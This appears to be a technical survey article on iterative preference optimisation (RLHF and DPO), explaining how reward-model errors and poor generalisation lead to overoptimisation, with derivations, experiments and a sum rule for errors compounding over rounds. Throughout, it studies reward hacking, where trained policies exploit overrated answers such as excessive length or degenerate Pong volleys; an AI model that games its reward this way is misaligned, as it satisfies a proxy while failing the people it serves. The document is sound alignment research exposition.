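# Why reward-model generalisation matters when language models are aligned over repeated rounds of preference optimisation

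## What repeated preference optimisation is and where its reward comes from

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between answers. A judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training then makes answers like the chosen one more probable. Developers apply it after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, because that alone does not teach it to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Repeated preference optimisation runs in *rounds*. In each new round, the newly trained model writes new answers, the judge compares them, and training runs again.

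In reinforcement learning terms, the model being trained is the *policy*. It is a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y\mid x)$. The *labeller* is whatever ranks the answers in a round. It can be people, a second neural network, a program that checks answers against rules, or the policy itself. People are slow and expensive, so developers often rank answers with a learned score that was fitted to an earlier model's answers. Each round moves the policy further from those answers, so whether more rounds help depends heavily on how well the score generalises.

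### From comparisons to a score

A *preference pair* is a prompt with two answers, $y_w$ (the winner) and $y_l$ (the loser). The usual way to turn pairs into a score is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden *true reward* $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

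$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. They also thought the model slightly underestimated human error, since people make some mistakes however far apart the options are, so they assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

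An *explicit reward model* is a separate network that estimates the true reward. It is usually a copy of a language model in which a layer that outputs a single number replaces the layer that predicts the next word. Its output $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, is a *proxy reward*. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

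Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The loss is close to zero when the winner scores far above the loser and large when the loser scores higher. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's engineers modified this loss to require a wider gap in score when annotators had called one answer much better. They dropped the requirement for Llama 3 because it helped less as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

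These formulas use only the differences between rewards, so adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward changes no prediction. Direct preference optimisation relies on this property.

### The penalised objective and the implicit reward

With a reward $r$ in hand, the standard aim is a policy that earns a high reward without straying far from a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model after supervised training on example answers:

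$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The *KL divergence* is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, which gives some protection against a reward that fails to generalise, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

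This problem has an exact solution. For a single prompt, both terms fit under one average, because $r$ is the same as $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big]$$

The denominator on the right is not a probability distribution, since it need not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum over all answers, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it one:

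$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The objective then equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore $\pi_r$, which is the reference model with the probability of each answer scaled up or down according to its reward.

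The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the reward can move the policy from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 20% and answer B 80%, and the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. The best policy picks A 40% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 65% with $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$. If the reward ranks the two answers in the wrong order, a small $\beta$ makes the policy pick the worse one almost every time, even when the reward error is modest.

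For a real language model nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because the sum runs over every possible answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around this by trial: the policy samples answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) nudges the policy towards the better ones. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward:

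$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels as soon as the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference between two answers. What remains, with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi_r$, is the *implicit reward*:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

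Putting this score in the place of $r_\phi$ turns the reward model's loss into the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Training on this loss requires no separate reward model and no sampling during training. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy's implicit reward is 0.59 for A and −0.41 for B, which preserves the one-point gap between the rewards but not their absolute level. Each training step raises the probability of winners relative to losers, most strongly for pairs in which the loser currently has the higher implicit reward.

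The implicit reward is defined for every answer, including answers that nobody has compared, so a DPO-trained model can serve as a labeller. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can express any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model, up to a prompt-dependent amount that doesn't affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The theorem does not show which reward training on a finite set of pairs will find. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found the implicit reward less accurate than an explicit one on unfamiliar data.

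### The loop

A full round runs as follows.

1. Developers choose a set of prompts, either the previous ones or new ones.
2. The latest policy writes several answers to each prompt.
3. If the labeller is a reward model that developers keep up to date, people compare some of the new answers and the reward model trains on their verdicts.
4. The labeller scores or compares the answers. A common rule keeps the best and the worst answer to each prompt as one preference pair and throws the rest away.
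5. The policy trains on the pairs with the DPO loss, or trains against the score by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for leaving the reference model.
6. The result becomes the latest policy, and perhaps also the new reference model, and the loop returns to step 1.

*Iterative DPO* is this loop with DPO in step 5. It uses two scores. The labeller's score determines which answer in each pair is preferred, and the newly trained policy's implicit reward then extends those preferences to all answers outside the pairs. Either score can be wrong on unfamiliar answers, and even if one generalises well, the other may not.

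### New answers, new prompts

Lin and colleagues distinguish two ways in which data can become unfamiliar to a reward. In a *response shift*, the prompts are of the same kind but the answers come from a different source. To test this, they took a reward trained on UltraFeedback, a public collection of ranked chatbot answers, and applied it to new answers to the collection's held-out prompts. Some of these answers came from Meta's Llama 3 8B and some from a version of that model after iterative DPO. In a *prompt shift*, the prompts change. To test this, they trained a reward on summaries of Reddit posts and applied it to summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Repeated training necessarily causes a response shift, because every round changes the model that writes the answers. It can also involve a prompt shift, because developers often introduce new prompts. Meta's team, for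 example, made the prompts harder after each round of Llama 3's training.

The usual measure of how well a reward generalises is *ranking accuracy*, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. The measure works equally well for explicit and implicit rewards because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

Accuracy is easy to misread, though, because it depends heavily on how close in quality the two answers in each pair are. The helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* ranked 80.7% of pairs correctly on Meta's helpfulness test set where annotators had called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% where they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. Answers tend to get better from round to round, and good answers are harder to tell apart. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement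 Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured 74% accuracy on answers from their early models, 70% on answers that an early reward model had selected, and 67% on answers from later, further-trained policies. Their reward model had trained on all three kinds, so they attributed the decline to harder comparisons. A fall in accuracy between rounds is therefore weak evidence of failed generalisation on its own. Comparing two rewards on the same shifted pairs, as Lin and colleagues did, gives clearer evidence.

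Accuracy averaged over pairs is also a weak measure of how well the reward judges the few highest-scoring answers, which are the ones training makes more probable. A reward with respectable accuracy can still lead to *overoptimisation*, where training continues after increases in the proxy reward have stopped increasing the true reward.

### How rounds came into use

Researchers adopted rounds because a reward model fitted only once, at the start, had worked badly. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots from comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. The agent learned from the current reward model while a labeller compared clips of its behaviour and the reward model was refitted to all the comparisons so far. In one test, the reward model received only comparisons from the beginning of training, and the agent performed poorly. In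 Pong it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The early clips had conveyed only part of the task. Human error cannot explain the failure, because the comparisons in this test came from the game's real score.

The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) names work by Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 as an early use of repeated rounds in language models. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave the fullest early account. They had noticed that their reward models grew less reliable at high scores, and suspected this was because early models had written few answers good enough to score that high. So they had crowdworkers converse with their best current policy, added the new comparisons to the old, trained new reward models and then new policies, and repeated this roughly every week.

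The evidence that collecting fresh comparisons helps is better than most, because the experiment controlled for the amount of data. One policy was trained with about 44,000 comparisons of early answers. The other used the same number, drawn equally from early answers, answers selected by a reward model, and answers from later policies. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This shows that fresh comparisons improved the policy more than the same number of old ones, though the experiment covered only helpfulness and compared a single pair of training runs.

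Meta adopted the weekly schedule for Llama 2, collecting over a million human comparisons and training five successive versions. It did so because, according to *Llama 2*, a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when it has not trained on answers from the latest policy. The third version, trained only on samples from the second, became worse at writing rhyming lines, a problem the reward model had not caused. The engineers then mixed in the best samples from all earlier versions. For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds and replaced PPO with DPO, which needed less computing power and did better on tests of instruction following. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the reward model trained on all preference data collected so far, while DPO used mainly the latest batches so that the pairs would resemble what the current policy writes.

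Xu, Lee and colleagues introduced the name iterative DPO in *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (December 2023). They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 10,000 human preference pairs. They then had it write four answers to each of 20,000 further prompts, used an existing reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained again on the old and new pairs. An automatic judge preferred the model to an older OpenAI model on 50.2% of test prompts after the first round and 53.6% after the second. The second round also used many more prompts, so the gain does not isolate the effect of adding fresh answers.

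In the same month, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) arrived at iterative DPO from theory in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. They argued that learning the best policy from a fixed dataset requires data that covers the whole space of prompts and answers, which is far too large to cover. Collecting comparisons between answers the current policy produces avoids this problem. In May 2024, *RLHF Workflow* (2024) still described iterative DPO as largely unexplored, and it published a recipe for others to reproduce.

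Research on repeated preference optimisation has continued. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, whose latest version covers work up to September 2025, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat online and iterative variants as one of the field's main research questions. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) describe *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* as the first systematic study of what happens to overoptimisation over several rounds. They mention that iterated RLHF is widely used in industry, but only in passing and without examining current systems. Llama 3's six rounds, from 2024, remain a better-documented case.

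### Who labels, and what each round departs from

These systems all run the same loop, but they differ in two choices that shape what becomes of an error in the reward.

| Work | Labeller | Starting point or reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Reward model retrained on fresh human comparisons | A new policy every round, from the initial model |
| *Llama 2* | Reward model retrained on fresh human comparisons | Base model as the start of each version; PPO penalty against the original policy |
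| Xu and colleagues | Fixed external reward model | Supervised model as the start of both rounds |
| Xiong and colleagues | External reward model or people | Original model as the reference throughout |

The first choice is who or what labels the policy's answers. A fixed external reward model is inexpensive and consistent, but the policy's answers drift further and further from those the reward model was trained on. Retraining the reward model on fresh labels addresses the drift directly but requires new human judgements every round, which *RLHF Deciphered* describes as expensive and slow. Llama 3 is close to this option because people ranked new answers in each round, though much of their ranking was used directly for DPO and the retrained reward model served mainly to select and filter other training data.

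The remaining option is to let the policy label its own answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, prompted the model to grade each answer out of five, hoping that its grading would improve along with its writing. A DPO-trained model can instead score answers with its implicit reward. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler version still, in which the reward is the log-probability the current policy assigns to the answer. In all three methods, the labeller changes every round, but no new outside judgement corrects it.

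The second choice is which model each round starts from. It has two parts that people often confuse: the starting weights for training and the reference model in the penalty. For the starting weights, Wolf and colleagues list restarting from the original supervised model, continuing from the latest policy, and interpolating between them. Restarting discards the optimisation already done, while continuing keeps it, along with any flaws the policy learned in earlier rounds that later rounds cannot undo. Yuan and colleagues continued from the latest model.

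Keeping the original model as the reference makes the penalty apply to the policy's total departure from that model. Replacing the reference every round, as *Why Self-Rewarding Works* does, penalises only the latest round's change, so the policy can still move far from the original model over several rounds. Xiong and colleagues kept the original model for this reason. In their analysis, updating the reference resembles maximising the reward with no penalty. The implicit reward also depends on the reference. It reflects everything the policy has learned since the start if the reference is fixed, but only what the last round changed if the reference is the previous round's model.

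## How an error in the reward becomes a worse model in a single round

A reward model that scores almost every answer correctly can still produce a bad policy. Training moves the policy towards answers with high scores, and some answers score high only because the reward model overrates them.

### Why optimisation favours overrated answers

The best policy under the penalised objective multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the result. In practice $r$ is the proxy reward. If the proxy is the true reward plus an error, $r_\phi = r^* + \delta$, the multiplier splits into two factors:

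$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}\; e^{\delta(x,y)/\beta}$$

The first exponential is the change developers want. The second raises the probability of every overrated answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the error.

Suppose the reference model gives one bad answer with probability 0.1%. The answer's true reward is −1, but the reward model scores it +1. For all other answers, the true reward and the score are both 0. The optimal policy then gives the bad answer 0.7% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$, 13% with $\beta = 0.2$, and 96% with $\beta = 0.1$. In the last case, the average proxy reward rises to 0.96 while the average true reward falls to −0.96. The error would be hard to detect with a test set, since only about one in 500 pairs drawn from the reference model contains the bad answer.

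Rarity under the reference policy gives little protection against an overrated answer. An answer with reference probability $p$ gets most of the optimal policy's probability once its lead in score exceeds roughly $\beta\log(1/p)$, which is 0.69 points in the example with $\beta = 0.1$. An answer a thousand times rarer needs only twice that lead. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, though. PPO can reinforce only answers that the policy samples, so it may never find a one-in-a-million answer unless training first makes similar answers more common.

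Underrated answers don't offset overrated ones. The trained policy gives an underrated answer less often, which does little harm as long as other good answers remain. So even errors that average zero over the reference model's answers average more than zero over the trained policy's answers. If the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, with variances $v$ and $s$, the best policy raises the average true reward by $v/\beta$ and the average error by $s/\beta$. Its KL divergence from the reference model is $(v+s)/2\beta^2$, so both increases are proportional to the square root of the KL divergence.

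In this mild case, the proxy exaggerates the improvement, but the true reward never falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call this case regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The true reward declines only if the proxy's errors get worse in the region where training pushes the policy.

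### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure that decline, but collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. In place of human judges, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They used this *gold* model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. Finally, they optimised a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

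They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model's weights. Its KL divergence has a simple formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves described the gain in gold reward:

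$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In both curves the gold reward rises, peaks and then falls. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond that point the trained policy is worse than the untrained one, even though its proxy reward is still rising. The formulas were fitted to data rather than derived, and the second one breaks down near $d = 0$. But Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

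They attribute most of the decline, and so most of $b$, to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the policy then makes its answers longer than is useful.

Larger reward models delayed the decline. For reinforcement learning, the same value of $a$ fitted every size of reward model, and only $b$ changed, shrinking as the reward model grew. More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from the training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

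The KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but not a measurably higher gold reward, so it worked much like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

The gold model's labels contained no noise, and the experiment left out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want. That gap also causes overoptimisation, so the measured decline may understate the real one. Later researchers adopted the gold-model design, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), for example, used it to test whether combining several reward models reduces overoptimisation.

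The role of data is clearer since Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They first proved a ceiling for a simplified world in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no method can gain more than

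$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The reason is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $N$ normal draws beats the average by only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. Moving the policy further than about $\log(pM)$ therefore gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. With $p = 1$, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about a quarter.

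The proof leaves out most generalisation, because in its simplified setting a comparison gives no information about answers outside the compared pairs. Real reward models do generalise, but when Aouad and colleagues raised the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the models' peak gold reward still grew about as slowly as the formula predicts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the experiment is better evidence for strongly diminishing returns than for the exact formula. The experiment also involved no policy training, only best-of-n sampling and reweighting of answers from the original model.

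### The same curve in DPO

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the true reward still rises and then falls with DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit and samples no answers during training. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 preference pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same implicit reward. They trained each combination of model size and method at seven values of $\beta$, so that the models ended up at different KL divergences from the reference model. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

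With all three methods, the win rate rose with the KL divergence up to a point and then fell. Models with a small $\beta$ often did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse as their KL divergence kept growing. They had not yet seen any pair twice, so repeated passes over the data can't explain the decline.

The 1B model moved furthest from its reference model, performed worst and started to overoptimise almost immediately. The larger 6.9B model declined less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the results confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but not that the curve has a logarithmic term. Win rates followed a similar pattern for DPO and SLiC with Google's Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's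 helpfulness and harmlessness data.

They trace the problem to how little the preference pairs constrain the policy. The DPO loss depends only on the answers in the pairs, so many policies can achieve the same loss. Take three possible answers, A, B and C, and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability. The data contain two contradictory pairs, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The loss is lowest when A and B remain equally likely. A policy that splits all its probability equally between them achieves this, but so does one that gives almost all of it to C, which is in neither pair, and splits the rest equally. In a small artificial environment with a single preference pair, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data. The amounts varied a lot between runs, as expected if the loss doesn't determine them.

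DPO leads to the same result in a different way. PPO finds overrated answers by sampling and scoring them, whereas DPO can make an unjudged answer more likely without ever generating it.

### Why test accuracy guarantees little

In the DPO experiments, checking the reward on held-out pairs before relying on it was of little use as a safeguard, because the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no relation to the win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

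Fluri and colleagues (2024) give a theoretical reason in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They compare a reward model's average error on its data distribution with the *regret* of the policy trained with that reward model, meaning how far the policy's true reward falls short of the best achievable. If the data distribution gives every possible answer some probability, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can stay within that error and still lead to a policy with high regret.

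A single prompt shows why both statements hold. Let $\epsilon$ be the average size of the error and $m$ the probability of the rarest answer in the data distribution. Without a penalty, the best policy picks the answer with the highest proxy reward. Its regret is at most the error on that answer plus the error on the truly best answer, and these two errors can't add up to more than $\epsilon/m$, or the average would exceed $\epsilon$. This bound is useful when there are ten possible answers. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ answers of 20 tokens, so $m$ is at most about $10^{-94}$ and no achievable $\epsilon$ is small enough. Conversely, if all the terrible answers together have a probability below $\epsilon$, a reward model can overrate one of them by the full range of the reward while its average error stays below $\epsilon$.

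Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when the objective penalises departure from a reference model. The earlier example is such a case. The average error was only 0.002, but the policy still gave the bad answer 96% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. The worst-case results of Fluri and colleagues prove that a harmful reward model with low error can exist, but do not show how often ordinary training produces one.

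Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how accuracy relates to outcomes in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B, each on data with a different proportion of flipped labels, and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. They measured the gain in gold reward from optimising a proxy as a share of the gain from optimising the gold reward directly. Accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO without a KL penalty, but reward models of similar accuracy still led to quite different policies. Flipped labels are also a fairly harmless kind of error. Accuracy may be worse at predicting the effects of an error such as a preference for long answers, which pushes every answer in the same direction.

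For PPO, accuracy on test pairs predicted the result best when the gold model ranked the preferred answers near the top and the rejected ones in the middle. For best-of-n sampling, pairs of middling and poor answers worked better. Wen and colleagues think this is because PPO optimises harder and so reaches the highest-ranked answers, where the reward model's accuracy matters most. Taking the test answers from the model to be trained did not reliably improve the prediction.

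### Accurate rewards that barely move the policy

A reward model can also fail without overrating anything. Policy gradient methods such as PPO make an answer more likely to the extent that its reward exceeds the average reward of the policy's current answers. If all the likely answers score almost the same, training changes the policy very little, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, made this precise with the *reward variance*, the variance of the proxy reward over answers drawn from the policy. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

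$$\big(\text{average reward variance of the initial policy}\big)^{-1/3}$$

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer, for the true reward as well as the proxy. A second proof covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every answer. In that setting, a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow, while one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly can make it fast if it gives a very high score to one good answer. Both proofs assume exact gradients and very small training steps.

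Their main experiment trained Pythia 2.8B with a policy gradient method, using a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Five proxy reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. A sixth was ArmoRM with its scores compressed, so that it ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. Training on this proxy raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the true reward more than training on it directly.

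After one epoch, reward variance correlated with the gain in true reward at 0.83, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. Accuracy alone had a negative correlation, but that figure means little because the comparison included a perfectly accurate reward model built to train the policy slowly. More accurate reward models did, however, generally reach a given true reward at a lower KL divergence. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. In a second experiment, the public reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and raised the proxy reward most, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise accordingly.

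The theorem is about methods that train on the size of the reward, so it poses no direct obstacle to iterative DPO if the labeller only picks the best and worst answer to each prompt. In that case, squeezing the labeller's scores together without changing their order leaves every preference pair the same.

### What reward benchmarks predict

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well such a score can guide the choice using *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. On most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with results in best-of-16 sampling.

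Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. The policy was Tulu 3 8B after supervised training, which averaged 54.1 on their tests before PPO.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 9 built from Tulu models, with Tulu preference data | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| 3 built from Tulu models, deliberately poor | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
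| 3 built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| 2 built from Tulu models, with other preference data only | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

The benchmark identified the very bad reward models but barely predicted how much the decent ones would improve the policy. The top scorer, at 72.9, improved it by only 0.4 points, while a Tulu-based reward model that scored 49.8 improved it by 6.1. The three Llama-based models were the best of the 17 at best-of-16 sampling, so they were not bad judges in general. But sampling 16 answers moves the output only 1.8 in KL divergence from the original model, and PPO can move it much further.

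Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should be built from the same model as the policy and trained on similar prompts. They advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than download the model itself. The pattern held on the other benchmarks they checked and at a second strength of the KL penalty, but the finding about shared origin is based on three reward models and one policy.

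Benchmarks closer to the intended use seem to predict the trained policy's results better. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also trained a Tulu 3 8B policy with each of 17 reward models, but on multilingual prompts. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained policies' results, while accuracy on a new benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%.

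*R-Align* (2026) found that, for reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict, the accuracy of the verdicts was again a weak predictor of the trained policies' performance. A score that also counted whether the reasons were sound had a correlation of 0.95 with that performance on one benchmark, HelpSteer3. A reward model that prefers the right answer for the wrong reason passes an accuracy test, but it is likely to misjudge answers once training produces ones for which that reason no longer indicates quality.

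## How reward errors add up over repeated rounds

In a single round, an error $\delta$ in the reward multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, before normalisation. The effect of further rounds depends mainly on the reference model. If each round uses the latest policy as its reference, the factors from successive rounds multiply, whereas if every round uses the original model, only the latest reward counts.

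### The sum rule

Suppose that every round finds the exact best policy for its reward, and that its reference is the policy from the round before. Call the original model $\pi_0$ and the reward in round $t$ $r_t$. Then

$$\pi_t(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_t(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_t(x)}$$

The same formula gives $\pi_{t-1}$ in terms of $\pi_{t-2}$, and so on back to the original model. The constants $Z_t$ depend only on the prompt, so a single normalisation can replace them all:

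$$\pi_T(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x,y)\Big)$$

By the *sum rule*, the final policy depends on the sum of the rewards from all rounds, and therefore on the sum of their errors. Because the sum is $T$ times the average, $T$ rounds with a penalty of $\beta$ give the same policy as one round on the average reward with a penalty of $\beta/T$. If the reward is frozen, meaning the same in every round, $T$ rounds at $\beta$ give the same policy as one round on that reward at $\beta/T$.

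In the earlier example of an overrated bad answer, five rounds with $\beta = 0.5$ have the same effect as one round with $\beta = 0.1$, so the bad answer's share rises from 0.7% after the first round to 96% after the fifth.

The KL divergence measured within each round can understate how far the policy has moved from the original model. If the proxy reward is normally distributed over the original model's answers, every round has the same KL divergence from its own reference, but the divergence from the original model grows as $T^2$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. After ten rounds with a KL divergence of 1 each, the divergence from the original model is 100.

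If the reward stays frozen over repeated rounds, the policy ends up giving only the highest-scoring answer. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) similarly proves that each round of iterative DPO with a moving reference brings the policy closer, in KL divergence, to the best policy according to whatever judges the answers. If the judge ranks a wrong answer highest, the policy converges on that answer.

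### Keeping the original model as the reference

If the reference is always $\pi_0$, the exact solution in round $T$ is $\pi_0\,e^{r_T/\beta}$, rescaled. Earlier rewards drop out, along with their errors. If the reward is also frozen, every round has the same solution, so rounds after the first change nothing.

In real training, later rounds can still help, because one round rarely reaches the exact solution. Xiong and colleagues give an example with rejection sampling, which draws answers from one distribution and discards some so that the rest follow another. If the best answer scores one point above a typical one and $\beta = 0.1$, going straight from the original model to the target policy accepts only about 0.004% of samples. Xiong and colleagues instead use a series of intermediate policies, $\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta_i}$, with a gradually smaller $\beta_i$. With 11 steps, the acceptance rate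 at each step exceeds 36%. A moving reference would produce the same policies, but this process stops at a target chosen in advance.

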